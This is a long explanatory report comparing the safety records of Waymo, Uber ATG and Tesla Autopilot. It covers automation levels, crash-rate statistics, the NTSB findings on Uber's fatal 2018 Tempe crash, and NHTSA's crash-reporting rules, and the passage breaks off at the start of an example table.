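# The public safety records of Waymo, Uber ATG and Tesla Autopilot

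## What are the three cases, and what must a reader know to compare them?

Waymo, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) and Tesla are American developers of technology that does some or all of the driving in a car. They come up most often in arguments about whether self-driving cars are safe and whether their makers can be believed about it. The three have put quite different things on the road. Waymo runs a taxi service with nobody at the wheel. Uber ATG tested prototypes with an employee in the driver's seat and never opened a driverless service. Tesla sells cars that steer and control their own speed while the owner watches the road, and since 2025 it has also run a small taxi service.

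### The companies and their cars

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, with a limited start in Austin in 2024. These dates come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that Waymo was in 14 cities in September 2026, after openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Waymo's public safety data page lists 271.3 million "rider-only miles", which are miles driven with no human driver in the car, through June 2026. About 92 million of these were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin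 and Atlanta.

Uber's effort was shorter and has ended. ATG, based in Pittsburgh, ran its test cars with safety drivers, employees who were meant to take over when the automated system failed. In March 2018 one of these cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In December 2020 Aurora (2020), a self-driving start-up, announced that it was acquiring ATG, and Uber invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era* (Crowe, 2020) reported that Uber had given up on developing self-driving cars in-house. The Irish Times' *Uber sells self-driving car division to Aurora Innovation* reported that Uber was shedding expensive projects in 2020 in the hope of making a profit in 2021, and that the deal was due to close early that year.

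Tesla's record mostly concerns two products for private owners. The company designed Autopilot mainly for highways, while FSD (Supervised), short for "Full Self-Driving", also drives on city streets. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a report to shareholders, lists 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions, up from 0.95 million a year earlier. The figure includes customers who paid once up front. According to a footnote in the report, the product needs active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". The taxi service is newer and much smaller. It started as a pilot in Austin in June 2025 and by July 2026 had reached only a handful of other cities, in Texas and Florida, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026).

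### Who is watching the road?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself under all conditions). SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines these levels, and federal regulators use its vocabulary. The distinction that matters most for comparing the three cases is who is responsible for watching the road.

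At Level 2, a human is responsible for driving at all times. "You must constantly supervise these support features," SAE (2021) tells drivers in a one-page chart of the levels. A typical Level 2 system combines lane centering with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Autopilot and FSD (Supervised) are both Level 2, and such products are usually called driver assistance.

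A Level 4 system monitors the road itself and never requires a person to take over, but it works only under stated conditions, such as within a mapped part of a city. Waymo's taxis are Level 4. A Level 3 system monitors the road until it prompts the human to drive, and the human must be ready to take over. Cars with Level 3 systems are rare, and Level 5 cars do not yet exist. Engineers call any system at Level 3 or above an automated driving system (ADS).

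Uber's prototypes fit this scale awkwardly. SAE assigns a level by what a system's designers intend it to do, so a prototype driverless taxi counts as Level 4 even while a safety driver supervises it. But on each Uber test drive, a person was responsible for watching the road, just as in a Tesla.

When a human supervises the software, the crash record reflects the performance of both. If the software makes a mistake and the driver brakes in time, no crash is counted, and the software looks better than it is. The human can also make the record worse. The IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising wears down attention and that many drivers trust Level 2 systems too much. A crash that results from such inattention is partly the human's failure, but the software helped create the conditions for it. In rider-only miles, there is no driver to correct the software's mistakes or to become inattentive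 while supervising it.

### Crashes, miles and chance

Suppose two companies run driverless taxis in the same city. In one year, Fleet A has 20 cars in crashes and Fleet B has 5. To compare their safety, a reader must also know how far each fleet drove. The figures below are invented.

| | Vehicles in crashes | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
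| Fleet A | 20 | 10 million | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.1 |
| Fleet B | 5 | 1 million | 5.0 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| Human drivers, same city | 40,000 | 10 billion | 4.0 | 3.96 to 4.04 |

The miles are the exposure, meaning the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened. Dividing crashes by exposure gives the crash rate, and Fleet B's rate is two and a half times Fleet A's. A growing company will nearly always have more crashes each year, even if its cars are getting better. Readers therefore can't judge safety from a news report that gives a crash count without the mileage.

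To judge a fleet's crash rate, a reader also needs a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers. Here it is 4.0 crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had 40 crashes over Fleet A's 10 million miles. Fleet A's rate is 50% below the benchmark, and Fleet B's is 25% above it.

Five crashes is a very small number, so luck could have had a large effect on Fleet B's rate. A fleet whose underlying risk never changed might have three crashes one year and eight the next. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured rate that allows for this luck. The method used to calculate it would capture the true underlying rate at least 95% of the time if the exercise were repeated many times. Fleet A's whole interval lies below the human rate of 4.0, so chance alone is a poor explanation for its low rate, and statisticians would call the difference significant.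 Fleet B's interval runs from well under half the human rate to nearly three times it, so nobody can yet tell whether Fleet B is better or worse than a human driver. If it kept crashing at the same rate for 20 million miles, it would have 100 crashes and an interval of 4.1 to 6.1, which is entirely above the human rate.

Nearly all of the uncertainty in such a comparison comes from the smaller group. Waymo explains this with a school exam: if you want to know whether a class of 20 pupils did unusually badly, it makes almost no difference whether you compare them with 1,000 pupils in the district or 100,000 in the state. So a company can have a meaningful rate without matching the trillions of miles that Americans drive each year. How many miles it needs depends on how rare the event is. About 39,000 people died in US traffic crashes in 2024, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a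 year, or roughly 80 million miles for each death. Fleet A's 10 million miles are enough to learn something about its ordinary crashes, but far too few to draw conclusions about deaths.

A confidence interval accounts only for random variation. It doesn't correct for a bad comparison, such as comparing crash rates in quiet suburbs with those in a city center, or comparing all of a company's crashes, including minor scrapes, with only the human crashes reported to police. With enough miles, such a comparison will produce a very narrow interval around a misleading number.

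The units can also differ, because official summaries often count crashes, while a company's record counts its own vehicles that were in crashes. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo puts the national totals for 2022 at about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving about 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate therefore makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is. Both rates should count crashed vehicles, which is what "incidents per million miles" means from here on.

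Some companies publish miles per crash instead of crashes per mile. The two measures are mathematically equivalent but give different impressions. Waymo quotes an example from a checklist that researchers drew up for studies of this kind. One system travels 1 million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000, and another travels 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first system's crash rate is 25% below its benchmark and the second's is 50% below.

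These comparisons require mileage figures, which most companies do not publish. Since 2021, the federal Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes, but not how far they drove or whether a human was driving. According to the IIHS, Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage and other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the others' driverless cars crash. Even published totals can be ambiguous. Tesla announced in December 2026 that its taxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised miles.

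### Who regulates what

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and their equipment, and states regulate the human driver and most other aspects of how vehicles operate. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, guidance that NHTSA wrote for state legislatures in 2017, describes this division.

NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is part of the Department of Transportation. It sets safety standards for new vehicles, investigates suspected defects and can order a recall. The standards cover equipment such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags, and were mostly written with a human driver in mind. There are no equivalent standards for automated driving. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that no standardized method exists for evaluating the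 safety of systems from Level 2 to Level 4. NHTSA does much of its work on these systems after they are on the road, through investigations that generally take between 4 and 18 months. That may change, because the Trump administration is trying to write requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave in traffic, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

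The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), by contrast, chooses which crashes to investigate, determines why they happened and recommends changes to NHTSA, companies and states, but it cannot compel any of them to act. An NTSB report can contain severe criticism of a company or NHTSA and still have no legal consequence.

States decide whether a company may test automated cars on their roads and whether it may carry passengers in them, and their requirements differ widely. For example, Tesla's taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area run on FSD (Supervised) with a safety driver, under a California passenger-carrier permit. The great majority of the taxi fleet is in Texas and Florida, where, as Kothari notes, there are fewer restrictions. A Tesla owner generally needs only an ordinary license to use FSD, because at Level 2 the person behind the wheel is still the driver.

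### What each case can supply

The Uber ATG case is one fatal crash that the NTSB investigated in depth. One crash is too few to estimate a rate usefully, because the 95% interval around a single event runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 events. The case is valuable because investigators could examine how the company had set up its testing as well as what the car did.

Waymo provides crash rates for a large, known number of miles driven without a driver in the car. The company calculates these rates itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data for others to check.

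Tesla's public record includes company averages and many investigations of individual crashes. The averages cover driving by a very large number of customers, who were supposed to be supervising Autopilot.

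## What did the fatal Uber crash in Tempe show about how the company tested?

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 SUV with Uber ATG's automated driving system, which had been in control for 19 minutes. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber called a "vehicle operator," was the only person in the car.

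The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's sensor logs and video of Vasquez. Investigators found that Uber relied on a single operator to handle most emergencies and seldom checked whether that operator was watching the road.

### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. That was enough time to stop, but the software never correctly predicted her path.

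Uber's software predicted each object's path from the object's past positions and from a "goal", meaning what an object of that type usually does. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along the lane. The software labeled objects of unknown type "other", gave them no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded before the change.

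| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
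| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

Herzberg was crossing from left to right, and a few seconds of her past positions would have shown that she was heading into the car's lane, but the software discarded them each time it changed her label. When a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software predicted, based on an assumed goal, that she would travel along the road, parallel to the car. It planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking toward, 1.5 seconds before impact, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked. The car had slowed a little by then, but only because it was due to turn right at the next intersection.

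The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, a feature called action suppression. Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that didn't exist. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but nothing alerted the operator that it had begun.

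After the pause, the software would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. In Tempe, braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

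The late recognition did more harm than the one-second pause. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's braking limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. The limit on how fast the braking could increase would have kept it from reaching full force in time. Under the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

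The software also assigned no goal to people crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's movement, and only while it kept labeling the person a pedestrian. It never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian, and the NTSB's report is not quite consistent about why. One passage attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, while the analysis attributes it to the general difficulty of identifying objects. Uber knew that people jaywalk. It trained operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorized dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

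### Why Volvo's emergency brakes were off

Volvo sells the XC90 with City Safety, which warns the driver of an imminent collision and brakes automatically, including for pedestrians and cyclists. City Safety was active when a person drove Uber's test car but was switched off whenever Uber's software took over. Volvo and Uber explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and that the car's brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Both problems were real, but the companies solved them within nine months of the crash.

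Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its own system switched on. The car braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, missed her in 17 runs and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The car was also traveling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British organization, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. The ordinary production car would therefore probably have done better than the test car, though Herzberg might still have been hurt.

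### One operator, rarely checked

With Volvo's system off and Uber's own braking restricted, the operator was the main protection in an emergency. Uber used to put two people in each car, one to watch the road from the driver's seat and one to log the software's behavior on a laptop. In September and October 2017, it merged the two jobs. Uber told the NTSB that a new dashboard tablet had made the logging simple enough for one person, and that having one operator per car allowed it to run more cars.

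Some Uber employees had doubts about the switch from two operators per car to one. According to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), a feature on Vasquez and the crash, some heard that Uber wanted to spread its labor costs over more miles. Uber says that cost was not a factor. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told the magazine that companies typically use solo drivers only for more mature software, and that colleagues in training were "very uneasy". The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed the second operator while giving the remaining one more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet.

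Vasquez spent 34% of her time looking down toward the bottom of the center console while the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of Mill Avenue where the crash happened one loop later. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. According to a video service's records, her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip.

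Psychologists use the term automation complacency for the decline in a person's attention while supervising a system that usually works. The NTSB reviewed research on air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so improving the software can make its supervisor less reliable. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software in control. On the night of the crash, the software had handed control back to her once, for about ten seconds, more than 19 minutes before the impact.

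The industry already knew that people supervising a self-driving car can stop paying attention. Wired describes a 2013 trial in which Google let employees commute in its self-driving cars and told them to watch the road. They typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep. Google ended the trial within weeks and decided to build cars that don't need a person to watch the road, which is how Waymo's taxis now work.

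Uber could catch inattentive operators because a camera in each car filmed them. But supervisors rarely watched the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation, and the company could not document how often it checked the video. Its Tempe base had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez, who received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. One supervisor told Wired that managers hadn't wanted operators to think they were being spied on.

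### No safety plan and no safety manager

At the time of the crash, ATG had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. Those duties fell to the head of operations, who had no background in safety management. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward* reported that staff were instead expected to follow Uber's core values, including "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter."

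ATG often ignored the policies it did have. It required drug tests before hiring, at random and after a crash, but Vasquez had never taken one, even after Herzberg's death. A police officer trained to recognize drug use examined her at the scene and found no grounds for a test.

Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode, between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle struck the Uber car, and in two a passerby vandalized it. In one of the other two, the Uber car hit a bent post that stuck out from a bicycle lane. In the other, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The NTSB gives no mileage, so these numbers don't yield a crash rate. None of the incidents involved a collision with a pedestrian, so they gave little warning of the fatal crash.

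A better warning came from inside the company five days before the crash, when Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers. According to Wired, Miller complained that some operators seemed poorly trained and that they had damaged cars nearly every other day in February. That is far more often than 37 times in a year and a half, probably because Miller's count wasn't limited to crashes in autonomous mode. Miller urged the company to put a second operator back in each car and sharply shrink the fleet.

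### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also named three failings at Uber ATG that contributed to the crash: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of vehicle operators, and a lack of adequate ways to deal with automation complacency. It attributed all three to the company's "inadequate safety culture".

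One of two further factors the NTSB listed was Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired. Her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, and signs at the site directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet to the north. But the median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

The other factor was the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing". Under a 2015 order by Governor Doug Ducey, a company could test in the state without applying to anyone. A second order, issued less than three weeks before the crash, required a written statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside. Uber always had an operator in its cars, so it filed nothing. The 2015 order also set up an oversight committee, but IEEE Spectrum reported that it met only twice. A member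 told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws stifled innovation without adding much safety.

After the crash, Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's testing but did not change Arizona's testing rules. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, other developers could still test in the state just as Uber had. In letters sent that December, the NTSB (2019) urged Arizona to require developers to apply for a testing permit with a plan for handling inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application before the state issued a permit. It also asked NHTSA to make companies' voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory.

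### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash and resumed on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Its cars' top speed there was 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe.

The new software kept an object's past positions when its label changed and could treat a pedestrian as intending to cross away from a crosswalk. It no longer paused before emergency braking, and it would brake hard even if that could only make a collision less severe. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber re-ran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking in time to avoid her. This was Uber's own simulation of a crash that its engineers had already studied in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the software would have handled a different unexpected situation. Uber also reported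 that removing the pause had not caused more false alarms, but it had evidence for this only at speeds up to 25 mph.

Uber put two people back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The company created a separate safety department under an experienced manager. It also began building a safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and controlling risks across an organization.

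The NTSB found that keeping Volvo's automatic emergency braking on reduced the risk of testing. It said only that adding a second operator and new cameras "begins to address" the failures of oversight, and it used the same phrase for the planned safety management system. Uber expected to finish that system by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell ATG to Aurora.

### Why only the operator faced charges

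Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a one-page letter, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Jones Day (2019), a law firm, noted that the office gave no further explanation. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the prosecutors thought that Uber had behaved acceptably, that the law did not cover its conduct, or that they could not prove a case.

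In her letter, Polk sent the question of other charges back to Maricopa County and warned that the video of the collision probably did not show events accurately. She recommended that an expert work out what a person in the driver's seat would have seen, and when.

Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that safety advocates objected to holding the person behind the wheel responsible but not the employer or the car's designers. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment before trial on July 28, 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian*. The court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanor if Vasquez completed probation.

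The plea left a dispute about the phone unresolved. Vasquez's lawyers said that the show was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat while Vasquez looked at a work messaging program on a company phone. Vasquez had earlier told the NTSB that the personal phone was in a purse and that the distraction was the dashboard tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction at the time. The camera didn't capture what Vasquez was looking at. Vasquez was not watching the road in any of these accounts, but reading a work message would be a less blatant breach than watching television and would raise questions about how Uber communicated with operators on the road.

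*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. Nobody could have reacted usefully to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road continuously.

### What could an outsider have known?

Very little of this was public before March 2018. Uber boasted in late 2017 that its cars were covering 84,000 miles a week, which Wired describes as a sign of vitality in a secretive industry. Mileage shows how much testing took place, but not how well it went. Even a record without deaths would have been little evidence of safety, because at that rate the fleet would have needed about 18 years to cover the roughly 80 million miles that Americans drive for each road death.

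There were some hints of problems before the fatal crash. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to get a testing permit, which would have required it to report crashes and, once a year, how often the software disengaged. Uber shipped the cars to Arizona the next day, and Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed them. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who had advised California to revoke the registrations, warned that Arizona's permissiveness carried risks. In March 2017, an Uber test car ended up on its side after a collision in Tempe, though LAist notes that police cited the other driver.

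A careful observer could have concluded from these facts that Uber disliked oversight and that Arizona offered hardly any. Outsiders could not have learned from state filings that the software was not designed to account for jaywalkers, that Volvo's emergency braking was switched off, or that supervisors seldom checked the cameras. Arizona's committee and the state's transportation and public safety departments had collected no safety information from any company. Federal self-assessments were voluntary, and Uber did not publish one until November 2018. The list of 37 earlier incidents became public through the NTSB's investigation, and Miller's email through a later leak to the press.

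### The operator or the company?

People usually cite the Tempe crash as a lesson in safety culture, the shared values and habits that shape how an organization handles risk. A rival reading is that Vasquez broke a rule every operator knew, and that a person watching the road would have stopped the car. Prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only".

There is good evidence for the rival reading. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice and start responding to Herzberg. Street lighting was better than the video suggests, and in a police test an officer could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away. The officer had an easier task than Vasquez, since he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, but the NTSB's estimate also accounted for the curve before the crash site. Complacency doesn't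 fully describe what Vasquez did, either. The show was already streaming before the car reached a public road, which looks more like a decision than a gradual loss of attention.

Visual Expert, a website on human factors, makes the opposite complaint about the NTSB. It argues that the agency's verdict against Vasquez contradicts its own analysis, which stressed how badly people supervise self-driving cars. The two findings are compatible, because a person can be at fault for a lapse that her employer should have expected. Still, the NTSB made a judgment when it called her inattention the cause and Uber's choices contributing factors, and the same facts could support a different ranking.

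Part of the case against blaming Vasquez alone is that Uber had already caught 18 operators with phones, and it checked so rarely that it probably missed others. Two of the operators it fired told Wired that they would never have taken out their phones with a second person in the car, though both had a reason to shift the blame.

Even with Vasquez just as distracted, a different decision by Uber could have changed what happened. With Volvo's system on, the car would probably have missed Herzberg or hit her at a much lower speed. With the camera system that Uber installed later, a chime would have interrupted the 26.5-second glance on the first loop, and a supervisor would have received a report more than 20 minutes before the crash. An attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg too, but Uber ran up to eight shifts a day with 40 cars, and its testing was safe only if every operator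 stayed attentive all the time. Uber's responsibility is therefore hard to dismiss, even if Vasquez's conduct was as bad as the prosecutors said.

The evidence supports a more specific explanation of the crash than "safety culture". ATG put only one operator in each car, its supervisors seldom checked the cameras, and its emergency braking was weaker than the system it replaced. The missing drug tests and the lack of a fatigue policy also reflect badly on ATG, but the NTSB ruled out impairment and fatigue as factors in the crash. The NTSB did not investigate how other developers supervised their operators in 2018, so its findings don't establish that Uber was more careless than its competitors.

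## What crashes must companies report, and what do the reports leave out?

When Uber was testing in Arizona, no federal rule required companies to report crashes of self-driving cars. NHTSA created one in June 2021, the Standing General Order (SGO), which covers both automated driving systems (ADS) and Level 2 driver-assistance systems. The agency publishes the data every month.

Until then, NHTSA heard about such crashes haphazardly, from news reports, local police or companies that chose to notify it, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Manufacturers filed quarterly reports on some deaths and injuries. These had to include a death only if someone was already alleging a defect, and they did not identify which cars had automation, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

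The order names 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). They include carmakers, suppliers of driving software and operators of robotaxi fleets. Individual owners do not have to report. The order also covers prototypes, so a company that tested the way Uber did would now have to report its crashes.

### Which crashes count

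NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current crash-reporting rules, which took effect on June 16, 2025. The rules are stricter for automated driving systems (ADS) than for driver-assistance systems, because an ADS does all the driving.

| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to a hospital for treatment, air bag deployment, or a vulnerable road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
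| A vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where the automated car hit another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly report | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

Each crash falls under the first row that fits it. "Vulnerable road user" means anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so it includes motorcyclists as well as pedestrians and cyclists. An injury, air bag deployment or tow counts no matter which vehicle in the crash it involves. An automated car can also be "involved" without touching anything if its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others.

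Under the 30-second rule, a crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. An attempt to switch the system on counts too, even if it failed. Without such a rule, a company could leave out a crash because the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment. In Tempe, Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, so a rule based only on who was driving at impact might have classed the crash as human-driven.

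The rule also covers crashes that had little to do with the software. A car at 60 mph travels half a mile in 30 seconds, and a person may have been driving for most of that distance. A report therefore shows that the system was in use shortly before a crash, but not whether it contributed.

The deadlines run from the day a company receives notice of a crash, which can be long after it happened. Under the order, a signal from the car, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

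### What changed in 2025

NHTSA relaxed the order under the new Trump administration but did not repeal it. Some had publicly speculated in early 2025 that the administration would repeal it, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley. Companies previously had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to a hospital or involved a vulnerable road user. They complained that this kept staff on call through weekends and holidays. NHTSA accepted the point because its own follow-up often began several days later and most companies already contacted it directly after a serious crash.

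The amendment also ended monthly reports from companies that had nothing to report, and most duplicate reports of the same crash by different companies. The public lost little information through these changes. NHTSA estimates that complying with the order now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

Two other changes narrowed what companies must report. They no longer have to report a Level 2 crash whose only serious result was a tow-away, or a crash in which another vehicle hit an ADS car and did only minor damage to it. Earlier versions of the order covered every ADS crash. NHTSA explains that some types of crashes seldom led to follow-up, and that most crashes reportable under the old rules still are.

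State officials were less comfortable with the new damage threshold. *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), from the body that represents state motor vehicle agencies, argues that a car may have a defect even when someone else starts the collision. A robotaxi that fails to notice an approaching vehicle and move away may have faulty detection software, and a pattern of minor crashes could reveal the fault before anyone gets hurt.

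The threshold removes fewer crashes than AAMVA suggests. AAMVA's comment says a monthly report is required only if the damage exceeds $1,000 and the automated car was the striking vehicle or the only one, but under the order either condition is enough. If a driver runs into the back of a stopped robotaxi and causes $1,500 of damage, the operator must still report it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade association, says even a small fender bender can easily cost more than $1,000 on a car covered in sensors. The missing crashes are therefore probably very minor, but nobody outside the companies can count them.

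The amendment also makes trends harder to interpret. A drop in a company's reports after June 2025 could mean that its cars crashed less, or only that it no longer had to report some crashes.

### California's separate reports

California has its own reporting system, which Uber refused to join in 2016. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies that test autonomous vehicles to report, within ten days, any collision that causes property damage, injury or death. The rule sets no minimum amount of damage, so these reports can include scrapes that the federal order now leaves out. They also cover collisions in which the test driver was in control, and companies state on the form which mode the car was in. Companies must report their annual test mileage separately, in their disengagement reports.

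California's crash reports cover less in other respects, because they are limited to testing in the state and exclude Level 2 products, which fall outside its rules for autonomous vehicles. If a privately owned Tesla crashes in Los Angeles while using FSD (Supervised), Tesla files no such report with California, however serious the crash.

Tesla's Bay Area taxis run on FSD (Supervised), so they come under the lighter federal reporting rules for Level 2 systems. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) confirms that the criteria do not depend on whether passengers pay. Tesla would have to report a $2,000 scrape by one of its robotaxis in Austin but not the same scrape by one of its taxis in San Francisco.

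### Why the counts cannot rank companies

NHTSA publishes the crash data on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, with a long list of warnings. Companies do not have to report their mileage or fleet size, so the published counts are not crash rates.

Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they detect. A robotaxi operator owns and monitors its cars, so it can learn of a scrape almost at once. Most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners. Some of these cars transmit detailed data within moments of a crash. Others send nothing, and the manufacturer may never learn of the crash unless the owner reports it.

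Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, describes an NTSB investigation of Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks after it happened, from a social media post. It learned of another in Philadelphia a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but it had not designed the data collection program to transmit crash data.

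Differences in mileage and crash detection can together reverse a ranking of carmakers. In this invented example, Carmaker A's cars transmit crash data and most of Carmaker B's do not.

| | Carmaker A | Carmaker B |
|---|---|---|
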